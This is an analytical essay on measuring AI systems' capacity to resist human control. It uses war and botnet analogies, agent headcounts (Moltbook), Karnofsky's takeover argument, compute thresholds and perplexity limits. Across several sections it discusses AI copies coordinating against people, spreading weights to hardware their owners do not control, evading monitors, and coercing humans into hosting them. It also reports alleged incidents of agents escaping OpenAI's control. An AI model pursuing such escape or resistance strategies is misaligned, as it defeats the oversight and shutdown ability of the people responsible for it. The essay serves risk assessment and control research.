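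His theory divides strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the opponent's ability to fight, and indirect ones, which aim to destroy its will to fight. A strong side can attack directly with its army, or indirectly through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as killing civilians. A weak side can defend directly with its own army, or indirectly through guerrilla warfare. The strong side should win quickly if both sides take the same approach, because nothing offsets its advantage. If they take opposite approaches, the war drags on, which gives political opposition time to grow.

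He tested this on wars fought between 1800 and 1998, taken mostly from the Correlates of War data. He included a war if half the product of the strong side's population and armed forces was at least five times the weak side's full product. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which the approaches matched, while weak sides won 63% of those in which they did not. The mismatched wars lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 for the others. Their share of lopsided wars rose from 6% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950, and weak sides won more often over the same period.

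"Won" needs a qualification, because he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. His rates are therefore not comparable with Beckley's, which leave out unclear results. Counting this way would be generous to the weaker side in a study of who wins outright, but it is the better choice for a study of resistance, since a stalemate is a partial success for that side.

Other coding decisions are more worrying. Anyone who classifies a strategy from history books already knows how the war ended, which could bias the classification. Each war also received a single label, even though some involved several strategies.

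The 63% is also based on few wars. His percentages for each half-century imply that only about 22 of 170 wars were mismatched, and that the weak side held out in about 14 of them. It also held out in about 35 of the matched wars. A mismatch greatly improved a weak side's chances, but most weak sides that held out did so without one.

Some of the winners classed as weak were not really weak. The dataset measures strength by multiplying population by number of soldiers, which makes China the strong side in the Second Opium War and in its war with Japan in 1894–95. Britain and Japan were the attackers in these wars, so their victories don't show how a weaker defender survives.

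### What the body counts measured

Vietnam contained all four combinations of strategy at roughly the same time. Arreguín-Toft scores them separately:

| Contest | American approach | Opponents' approach | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Army operations against guerrillas, 1965–73 | Direct | Indirect | Guerrillas |
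| Forced resettlement and the killing of guerrilla leaders, 1965–73 | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

He judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. North Vietnam then scaled down the fighting and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal, which took four more years. He labels the whole war mismatched because he thinks the guerrilla contest decided it. That reading is defensible, but the table shows that it relies heavily on judgement.

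American commanders, by contrast, used enemy body counts and kill ratios as a key measure of progress while Robert McNamara was secretary of defense, as Kitchen notes. This made sense if heavy enough losses would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South, but nobody knew how heavy they would have to be. McNamara himself concluded in 1967 that inflicting such losses would have meant something close to genocide.

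In early 1968 communist forces attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Judged by the body count, which rose sharply, they suffered a dramatic defeat, but Mack considers the offensive a strategic defeat for the United States, whose position collapsed at the same time. President Johnson decided not to run again, and the government for the first time turned down a military request for more resources, in this case 200,000 men.

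Even a perfectly accurate count would have measured only the damage to North Vietnam's forces, while the outcome depended on how much longer each side would accept its own losses. A security team could make a similar mistake if it judged its progress by how many AI instances it had terminated. Even after it had terminated ten thousand, a copy of the weights on a server that nobody had found could be used to start more.

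### How forces are used

*Military Power* (2005), a review of Stephen Biddle's 2004 book of the same name, summarises his claim that how skilfully armies use their forces matters as much as their size or technology. Biddle argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that troops who move in the open in large numbers are killed. Armies survive by using cover, spreading out, moving in small units while others suppress the enemy with fire, and holding reserves in depth. An army that can't do all this may lose its numerical advantage before that advantage has any effect.

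Biddle tested the theory on battles that seemed to favour rival explanations based on numbers or technology. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, another review, these were the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British breakout in Normandy in 1944 and the 1991 Gulf War. He then tested it with statistics and computer simulation, and it did better than its rivals each time.

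Biddle says that the standard indices of capability predict military results no better than coin tosses, which is harsher than what Beckley later found. Biddle's theory covers conventional fighting over territory and leaves out guerrilla war. It can help explain why North Vietnam's poorly equipped regular army did better than a count of its weapons would suggest, but not how guerrillas in the South outlasted an army that kept beating them in battle.

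### Strength that fades with distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed the loss-of-strength gradient, the idea that a country is strongest at its home base and its strength declines as its forces move away. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, explains that a defender should therefore give in without a fight if the attacker's remaining strength on arrival still exceeds its own. Battles should happen where the two are about equal.

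Boulding drew this as a diagram, which Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, reproduce, with two countries on a line and each one's strength sloping down from its home. In the simplest version the slope is straight:

Strength at distance d = strength at home − (loss per kilometre × d)

Suppose a large country has a strength of 100 at home, a small one has 40, and their capitals are 8,000 km apart. Each loses 10 for every 1,000 km from its capital. The large country would reach the small one's capital with a strength of 20 against 40. The two are equal, at 30 each, 7,000 km from the large country's capital, so the large country dominates up to that point and the small one is safe in the last 1,000 km. Comparing their total strength would show only that the large country is two and a half times as strong.

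Boulding later came to think that distance was becoming less important. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues for bringing the gradient back because comparisons of states that leave it out get relative power wrong. The ratio of two CINC scores, for instance, is the same whether the countries share a border or have an ocean between them. The study is about what causes disputes, so it bears only indirectly on who holds out.

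Distance explains less about the outcome in Vietnam than one might expect. The United States moved half a million troops across the Pacific, and they usually won their battles. The gradient may have made the war more expensive, which would have affected the outcome through American politics, as in Mack's account.

### Whether resolve counts as power

Beckley argues that the Vietnam War doesn't discredit resource-based measures of power, because North Vietnam was more resolved than the United States, not more powerful. This is persuasive as a claim about power in general, since the United States could do many things that North Vietnam could not, and it could have continued the war.

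Resources and resolve are harder to separate when the only question is who can resist. A defender with enough people and supplies to last five years will outlast an attacker willing to fight for two years but lose to one willing to fight for ten. Each side's resources are the same in both cases. An assessment that leaves out the attacker's patience because it counts as "resolve" will therefore predict the same outcome in both cases and get one wrong.

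The defender's resolve resembles inclination, which the working definition of capacity takes as given. So Beckley is right to leave North Vietnam's resolve out of a measure of what it could do. But America's limited resolve was part of the situation North Vietnam faced, as much as the jungle was. It mattered little in the first weeks but a great deal at the top of the ladder, where resistance succeeds because the other side gives up. The definition specifies a determined attempt at control, but people's determination may fade after a month of blackouts.

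### Which explanations carry over to AI

None of these scholars was writing about software, so applying their work to AI is an analogy. The analogy fails most clearly for the defender's resolve. Arreguín-Toft attributes North Vietnam's resolve to nationalism and anger at the bombing, and software has no obvious counterpart to either. An AI agent might retry a blocked task a thousand times, but that persistence would come from its training and instructions. There is no particular reason to expect that deleting one copy of an agent would make the others resist harder.

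People's willingness to accept losses does carry over to conflicts with AI systems. Those who try to shut down an AI system lose whatever it was doing for them, and may give up as the losses mount, whether or not the system has anything like resolve. Mack's argument also implies that quiet resistance could last longer than an open attack. People accept huge sacrifices when they believe their survival is at stake, as the British did in the Second World War, so a government might tolerate long disruption to remove AI systems that it thought threatened the whole country. It might not tolerate the same disruption to remove a few agents that had done no visible harm.

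A weaker side can gain by avoiding the kind of fight the stronger side is best at, and this applies in part to AI systems. A system that tried to hold one data centre against its owner would lose when somebody cut the power, but one that scattered copies across rented servers would force the owner to search for them. Guerrillas, however, need a sanctuary and a population that supplies them, and the AI system would similarly need hardware out of its owner's reach and people or companies who kept it running, knowingly or not. It is also unclear whether delay would help the AI system. An occupying army gets more expensive every month, whereas engineers searching for copies may get better at it at little extra cost.

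Biddle's point about skill probably applies to AI more easily, although his evidence comes from armies. Two groups of agents with the same number of chips could differ greatly in how well they hid and coordinated, and two companies with the same number of engineers could differ just as much if only one had ever rehearsed a shutdown. Counting chips and engineers would not show these differences.

Physical distance may matter little, because a file of weights can reach another continent within hours and an order to delete it can arrive in under a second. But a company has less authority over programs on servers it doesn't own. It can stop programs on its own servers at once, but it needs the provider's cooperation to stop them on rented servers, and may need a foreign court if the provider refuses. The time needed to stop Deployment B, which has several owners, would depend on contracts and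 national borders.

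## Counting AI copies, agents and robots

A headcount is the measure of AI power most like a count of soldiers, but software has no bodies, so the total depends on what is counted. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set a team of agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. By his account, 16 agents, all instances of the company's AI model Claude, did the work over nearly 2,000 sessions. The project could correctly be counted as one model, 16 agents or nearly 2,000 sessions.

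### Choosing the unit

A count of AI models includes each set of weights once, however many copies are running. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected that about ten notable models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by 2026, and over 200 by 2030.

Counts of running agents are much larger and change by the hour. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning. Goldman (2026) reported that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands. The number could grow a hundredfold overnight with one person still in charge of all the agents.

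Hours of work are a steadier measure than the number of agents, because idle agents don't add to the total. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Sixty hours a day is equivalent to two and a half agents working around the clock.

The number of robots can differ from the number of AI systems controlling them. A welding arm that repeats one programmed motion is a robot, but it doesn't use an AI model. A single model on a distant server could steer a thousand delivery robots, and all of them would stop if the server did. If AI systems had to do without human workers, the number of robots they would need would depend on the infrastructure they had to maintain.

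### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Counts of registered agents are the easiest to inflate, because an account can exist without a running agent. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, launched on January 27, 2026 and reported 1.5 million registered agents within days. The security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned all those agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register, and had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

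| What one counts on Moltbook | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents advertised on the homepage some time later | over 2,800,000 |
| Registered agents when Wiz looked | 1,500,000 |
| Agents that posted or commented | about 185,000 |
| Active agents in the busiest week | about 124,000 |
| Human owners | about 17,000 |

The activity figures come from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which found that weekly activity fell more than tenfold after the launch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the homepage showing the figure of 2.8 million. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) followed 175,036 active agents over 61 days but could not tell which acted on their own and which had a person typing for them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners also wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

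What happened after the leak is the most useful evidence about the agents' capacity to resist control. Moltbook went offline for a while and reset every agent's access key at once, according to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the agents it classed as autonomous came back only when their owners noticed the outage and logged them in again. The reset removed all 1.5 million agents from the one place where they could meet, and their number didn't make this harder. It didn't stop the agents themselves, which ran elsewhere and had other jobs.

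### Turning chips into workers

Forecasters usually estimate how many AI copies a company's chips could run instead of using registries. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Most of the uncertainty comes from the next step, deciding how many tokens count as one worker.

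| How Epoch AI defines one worker | Workers |
|---|---|
| Tokens equal to eight hours of human thought, at 380 words a minute | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours' worth of software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Calculations equal to those of one human brain | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two methods into a central estimate of 7 million for OpenAI, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It says the brain-based method gives a figure 500 times smaller than its own, but the numbers it published differ by a factor of about 70. A few months later, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, gave a slightly lower estimate of 6.8 million for the entire world.

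Estimates for future systems vary even more. *Counting AGIs* estimates the number of copies by dividing the computing power used for a training run by the computing power needed to run one human-level system. For a system trained in about 2030, counting 13 tokens a second as one person, its several methods give results from 7,814 to 6.1 billion copies. The lowest figure assumes that the computing power needed to run a model rises in step with the computing power needed to train it, which the post describes as the least appealing of its methods. The highest assumes that the computing power needed to run a model stays flat.

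Speed also complicates the count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies on 6% of its compute, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. An economist might count these as 50 million workers, but a fast copy can't be in 50 places at once, as 50 workers can, and it stops when its server stops, whatever its speed. Speed would help it make better use of the minutes before a shutdown.

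### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The best-known case for taking headcounts seriously is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Earlier writers had worried about a single superintelligent system that could invent new weapons or outwit everyone. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them. The argument has five steps:

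1. An AI system can do whatever a skilled person working remotely can do.
2. Training such a system takes so much computing that the same hardware can then run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies coordinate with each other against people.
4. They obtain hardware that people cannot shut down.
5. A population of that size, with resources to match, can defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky assumes the first and third steps for the sake of argument, since the post is about whether an attack could succeed and leaves open why one would happen. The second is a calculation. Its inputs are based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run a transformative AI system. Karnofsky takes 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ calculations per second for running one copy:

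10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the US armed forces, which it exceeds more than a hundred times over, and with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion, of which it is 6%. Halving and doubling the inputs gives:

| Training compute | Cost of running a copy | Copies for one year |
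|---|---|---|
| Halved | Doubled | 79 million |
| Halved | Unchanged | 158 million |
| Karnofsky's figure | Karnofsky's figure | 317 million |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 634 million |
| Doubled | Halved | 1.27 billion |

The conclusion survives all of these changes, since even 79 million skilled opponents would be alarming. But a factor of two is a gentle test for numbers this uncertain. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central figure for that input alone would cut the population to 32 million. (Karnofsky says that adopting all the central assumptions would raise it.)

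The result is also an amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long training took. If training took 100 days, the company's hardware could run 1.16 billion copies, but they would use up the same amount of computing in 100 days. Neither figure includes copies that the company could run on extra chips bought with the first copies' earnings, which Karnofsky expects to push the population into the billions.

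### Are the copies skilled, and would they cooperate?

The assumption about skill has become more plausible. Carlini's agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system for $20,000, without a person actively steering them. Epoch AI cautioned in 2025 that GPT-5 could not do many tasks with any amount of computing, so Epoch's figure of 7 million workers applied only to some jobs. Models have improved a lot since, but the caution still applies to any conversion from tokens to people. A copy that needs ten times as many tokens as a person for some task counts as a tenth of a worker on that task. Resisting a shutdown also takes particular skills, such as evading monitors, that a compiler project doesn't test.

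Cooperation is harder to judge. Identical copies might coordinate better than any group of people, because they have no rival careers and each could predict how the others would react by asking what it would do itself. If training gave one of them a goal, the rest probably have it too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train models to start and direct other instances as needed, because the gains are so large. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a group of agents did 90% better at research than a single agent. Another group of agents run by Anthropic, which looked for software flaws and reviewed one another's findings, kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run.

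In all these examples, people gave the agents a shared task and built the means for them to work on it. Agents on Moltbook had no shared task, and they barely interacted. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that when one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and that such exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks. These agents had little reason to organise, so the finding is weak evidence of what they could do if they tried. But it suggests that putting a million copies in one place isn't enough to make them act as a group.

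Copies with identical weights may still have different aims. A copy working for a company's security team has different instructions from the copy it is watching, and may follow them. Karnofsky's scenario requires most of these security copies to side with the copies they are watching. That is plausible if training gave every copy the same hidden goal, but much less plausible if instructions shape what each copy pursues.

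Coordination also gets harder as the group grows. When the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project, the standard tools for merging programmers' changes could not keep up. Cursor solved this by building a replacement from scratch, and its peak rate rose from about 1,000 changes an hour to about 1,000 a second. But every change now passes through that one system, where Cursor first sees conflicts between agents. Agents trying to avoid human control would need a channel that people could not read or close, and the more agents used it, the harder it would be to hide.

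### Hardware and position

Whoever trains the first human-level system will have the chips to run many copies, but the copies will not own those chips. Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug the servers, and concedes that they could attack "a few concentrated areas where most of the servers are". The AI systems would therefore need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting one for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work.

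A comment under *Counting AGIs* argues that if the weights leaked, or a system escaped and spread, the chips from one training run would no longer limit the number of copies, which could grow to fill most of the world's computers. Much of that hardware is outside the leading AI companies, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Because the copies would have escaped, this would be far more dangerous than 300 million copies in one company's data centres.

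The scenarios in Karnofsky's post don't support its claim that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." In one of them, people are cautious and allow very few human-level systems, and the danger comes from a single AI that breaks into enough servers to copy itself and then recruits a few human allies. It builds a large population only after it has found somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky also asks the reader to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet attacking civilisation over the internet. They would be frightening partly because nobody on Earth could shut them down.

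### A million attempts at the same lock

Large numbers could make up for a poor position in one way. Suppose each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a copy of the weights out of its data centre. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for a million instances and 0.2% for 2,000. On this reasoning, the larger deployment is hundreds of times more dangerous, even if each instance is nearly helpless.

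But attempts by copies of one model are far from independent, because the copies have the same knowledge and blind spots. If a lock stops one copy because the model doesn't know how to open it, it will probably stop all of them, and the whole group's chance of success stays close to one in a million. The actual chance is somewhere between that and the figure for independent attempts, since the copies would be working on different tasks and would find different opportunities. Repeated attempts also attract attention. If each one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm, a million of them would almost certainly set one off.

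Shared weights can help either the people trying to control the copies or the copies themselves. If engineers find a weakness in one copy, such as a phrasing that reliably makes it reveal its plans, it is likely to work on all the others. If one copy finds a way past a monitor, it will work for the others too, provided that copy can tell them. A headcount gives the same total for a million copies of one model as for a million different models, though a single discovery could disable all the copies and not all the different models.

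### Two botnets

Criminals have already run very large numbers of programs on other people's computers against the owners' wishes. They did this with botnets, which are groups of computers that an attacker has infected and can direct remotely. These programs were far simpler than AI agents, but defenders tried hard to stop them, and researchers counted those that remained.

The Rustock botnet had infected about a million computers and could send 30 billion spam emails a day. Its operators controlled all those computers through a small set of servers. In March 2011, after an investigation lasting months, Microsoft and US marshals seized servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities, and the botnet stopped sending spam. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) also credits Dutch police and a Chinese response team with blocking other ways the operators might have regained control.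 The computers were still infected the next morning, but the operators could no longer send them commands. Six months later, Microsoft (2011) reported that the number of internet addresses showing an infection had dropped from 1.6 million to 422,000.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, spread between computers by itself. Within months, a coalition of companies and researchers cut most of it off from its creators, though two slips in March 2009 let the creators regain part of it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. In the typical country the number fell by 37% a year, and national clean-up campaigns made no visible difference. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes how security staff still find worms more than a decade old in industrial systems, on old machines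 that can't be protected and are too important to turn off.

Counting infected machines was difficult. The Conficker logs contain 223 million internet addresses for 2009 alone, far more than the number of infected machines, because many providers repeatedly give the same computer a new address. In Germany an address typically changed every day, while in the Netherlands it could last for months, so a weekly count of addresses would have greatly overstated the number of infected machines in Germany.

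Structure explains what happened to the two botnets better than size does. Rustock stopped working once its few servers were gone, even though it had infected a million computers. Conficker's infections persisted because they needed no instructions to do so. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and Conficker's opponents were less determined by the end. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers left it alone because it no longer seemed a threat. Conficker had survived in the sense of the ladder's second rung, but its creators could do almost nothing with it.

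AI agents could resemble either botnet. An agent that sends each request to a model on a company's servers depends on that company as completely as Rustock's infected computers depended on their command servers. An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on the company, but it needs powerful chips, which are much easier to notice than a small worm on an old office computer.

### Deployments A and B by headcount

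Deployment A is 500 times as large as Deployment B by headcount. Both run the same weights, so a flaw engineers found in one would probably exist in the other. A's instances depend on one company, much as Rustock's computers depended on its servers, but no single order covers all of B's instances.

A better count would include only the copies still running an hour after somebody decided to stop them. Suppose B has five owners with 400 instances each, and two of them stop theirs within the hour, leaving 1,200 running. A's company needs only minutes to stop the instances it controls, so A would have as many left only if about one in 800 of its instances were already running outside the company's control.

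## Compute and the model quality it buys

Deployments A and B both run ten instances per chip, so A's lead is 500 to 1 whether one counts instances or chips. An analyst who treats these as two separate measures of A's lead is counting the same hardware twice, because the model and the number of chips roughly determine how many copies will run.

The two counts diverge only when the models differ. If B switched to a model that needed half as much computing per instance, it could run 4,000 instances on the same 200 chips. If the new model was also worse at its work, B might become less capable despite having twice as many instances.

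### Four things called compute

People use the word for at least four quantities:

- Training compute is the total number of calculations that went into making a model. It is a fixed figure about the past.
- Running compute is the hardware available to operate the model now, in chips or in calculations per second.
- Owned compute is every chip a company or country has, whatever the chips are doing.
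- Directable compute is the hardware an AI system could use against its owners' wishes, and for how long.

Suppose the model that A and B share took 10²⁶ calculations to train, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A's 100,000 chips could repeat the training in 29 days. B's 200 chips would need about 40 years, so B would look harmless if judged by what it could train, but those chips can run 2,000 copies of the finished model today.

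Only directable compute directly affects a system's capacity to resist. A system that has none isn't running, so it can't do anything to defeat a shutdown, however much compute was used to train it. The other three quantities matter through their effect on directable compute and how well the system uses it. Training compute makes a system more skilled, and a more skilled system might seize more hardware or make better use of what it has. Running compute limits how much the system can divert. Owned compute mostly helps the owner keep control, since the owner can use it to run monitors or search for stray copies. In the earlier example, where two of B's five owners stop their instances within an hour, B could still direct 120 chips at the end of that hour, while A could direct none.

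A large total does help before anyone gives the order to stop. If A's agents could divert 0.2% of their computing from their assigned work without anyone noticing, they would have 200 chips to use, as many as B has altogether. They could use these to plan or to look for flaws in the monitoring, but they would still lose them along with the rest when the company cut the agents off.

### How much compute AI systems have turned against their owners

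The evidence on directable compute is very thin. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleges that agents escaped the company's control at least 80 times during tests. It also alleges that hundreds of them broke out in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days.

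These are allegations, and The Rupture Brief gives no figure for the hardware involved. At ten instances per chip, 500 agents would occupy 50 chips, a trivial share of what a leading AI company runs. The two days are more informative than the number of agents, but they don't show how long the agents could have resisted people trying to stop them. Two days would be alarming if a security team had been trying hard to stop the agents throughout, but would be little evidence of an ability to resist if nobody had noticed them.

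A useful figure would multiply the amount of hardware by the time it kept running after the first attempt to stop the system. If 120 chips ran for five more hours, the system would have had 600 chip-hours. A company could estimate the time with a drill, by having some staff hide harmless programs on its servers and timing how long the others took to find and stop them all.

### Why laws use training compute

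Lawmakers have mostly chosen the first of the four quantities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a "frontier" model ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, with a common approximation for language models:

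Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The parameters are the numbers stored in the weights. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would fall under the European rule but not the American ones. No test of the finished model can give a regulator such early notice. Large training runs are also hard to hide. At the rate assumed above, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 chips more than three months and leave a record of large electricity bills and purchases.

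Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, adds that auditors can check the figure afterwards and compare it across companies. The article suggests using the threshold to select models worth examining, rather than to predict what they can do. This defence is sensible, but it still requires the most capable models to be above the threshold.

### Capable models below the line

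Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes training after the first stage. A reply to the post points out that the very largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

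Epoch AI calls this kind of progress software efficiency, meaning that developers reach the same capability with less compute. If it triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and would soon drop below the European threshold as well. Smaller training runs are also easier to hide, which could undermine some proposals for international agreements that assume inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to matter.

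McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, a rule aimed at the largest training runs did not cover the best-known alleged case of agents escaping their owner's control. Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, though it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold would cover more models, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve.

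Distillation is another way to get around the threshold. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student, although much of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training. Training a model on text written by another model raises a similar problem. Generating that text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate such text, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

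The third gap is reasoning at run time. Developers now train models to work through a problem at length before answering, which improves performance a lot for little extra training compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and the extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of total training compute, so lawmakers could reasonably ignore gains from later stages. Tools add to the problem, because the same model does better when it can search the web and run code.

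B's operator could therefore make its 2,000 instances more capable by giving them longer to think and better software, without changing the training compute.

### Perplexity

Perplexity tries to measure the quality that training compute buys, and it has the advantage of registering better algorithms too. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Testers then show it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. With p₁ to pₙ as those probabilities:

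Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also called loss, and lower is better. Two models that read the same four tokens might score as follows:

- Probabilities ½, ¼, ½, ¼: perplexity = (2 × 4 × 2 × 4)^¼ ≈ 2.83, log-perplexity ≈ 1.04
- Probabilities ½, ½, ½, ½: perplexity = (2 × 2 × 2 × 2)^¼ = 2, log-perplexity ≈ 0.69

The second model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

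OpenAI measures its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Most of that fall is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. But 13 models is a small sample, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small too. Mowshowitz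 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the change in rate is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

### The case for a limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures in November 2026 to support a proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that techniques for building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If new abilities arise mainly from better prediction, a company that tracks how well its models predict gets a warning even of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

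Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. One possible condition for crossing the limits is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls, today's methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will become more aware that they are being tested. Because a system that recognises tests and evades monitors is harder to stop, this is the best reason to think perplexity has some bearing on resistance.

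On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed having labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would loosen the limits as safety methods improve, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

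Perplexity also has advantages over benchmarks and counts of operations. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) acknowledges that loss has kept tracking progress, even as models have become too capable for many benchmarks to measure. Perplexity also improves when a company finds a better pretraining algorithm, which a count of operations would miss.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

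The first is that it doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's examples, which set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

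GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both beat it on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over almost three years, with little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Judged by perplexity alone, AI would have seemed to barely improve in that time. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason at length before answering doesn't lower its perplexity either.

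Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change a model's perplexity through their choice of training setup or test format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler versions probably exist.

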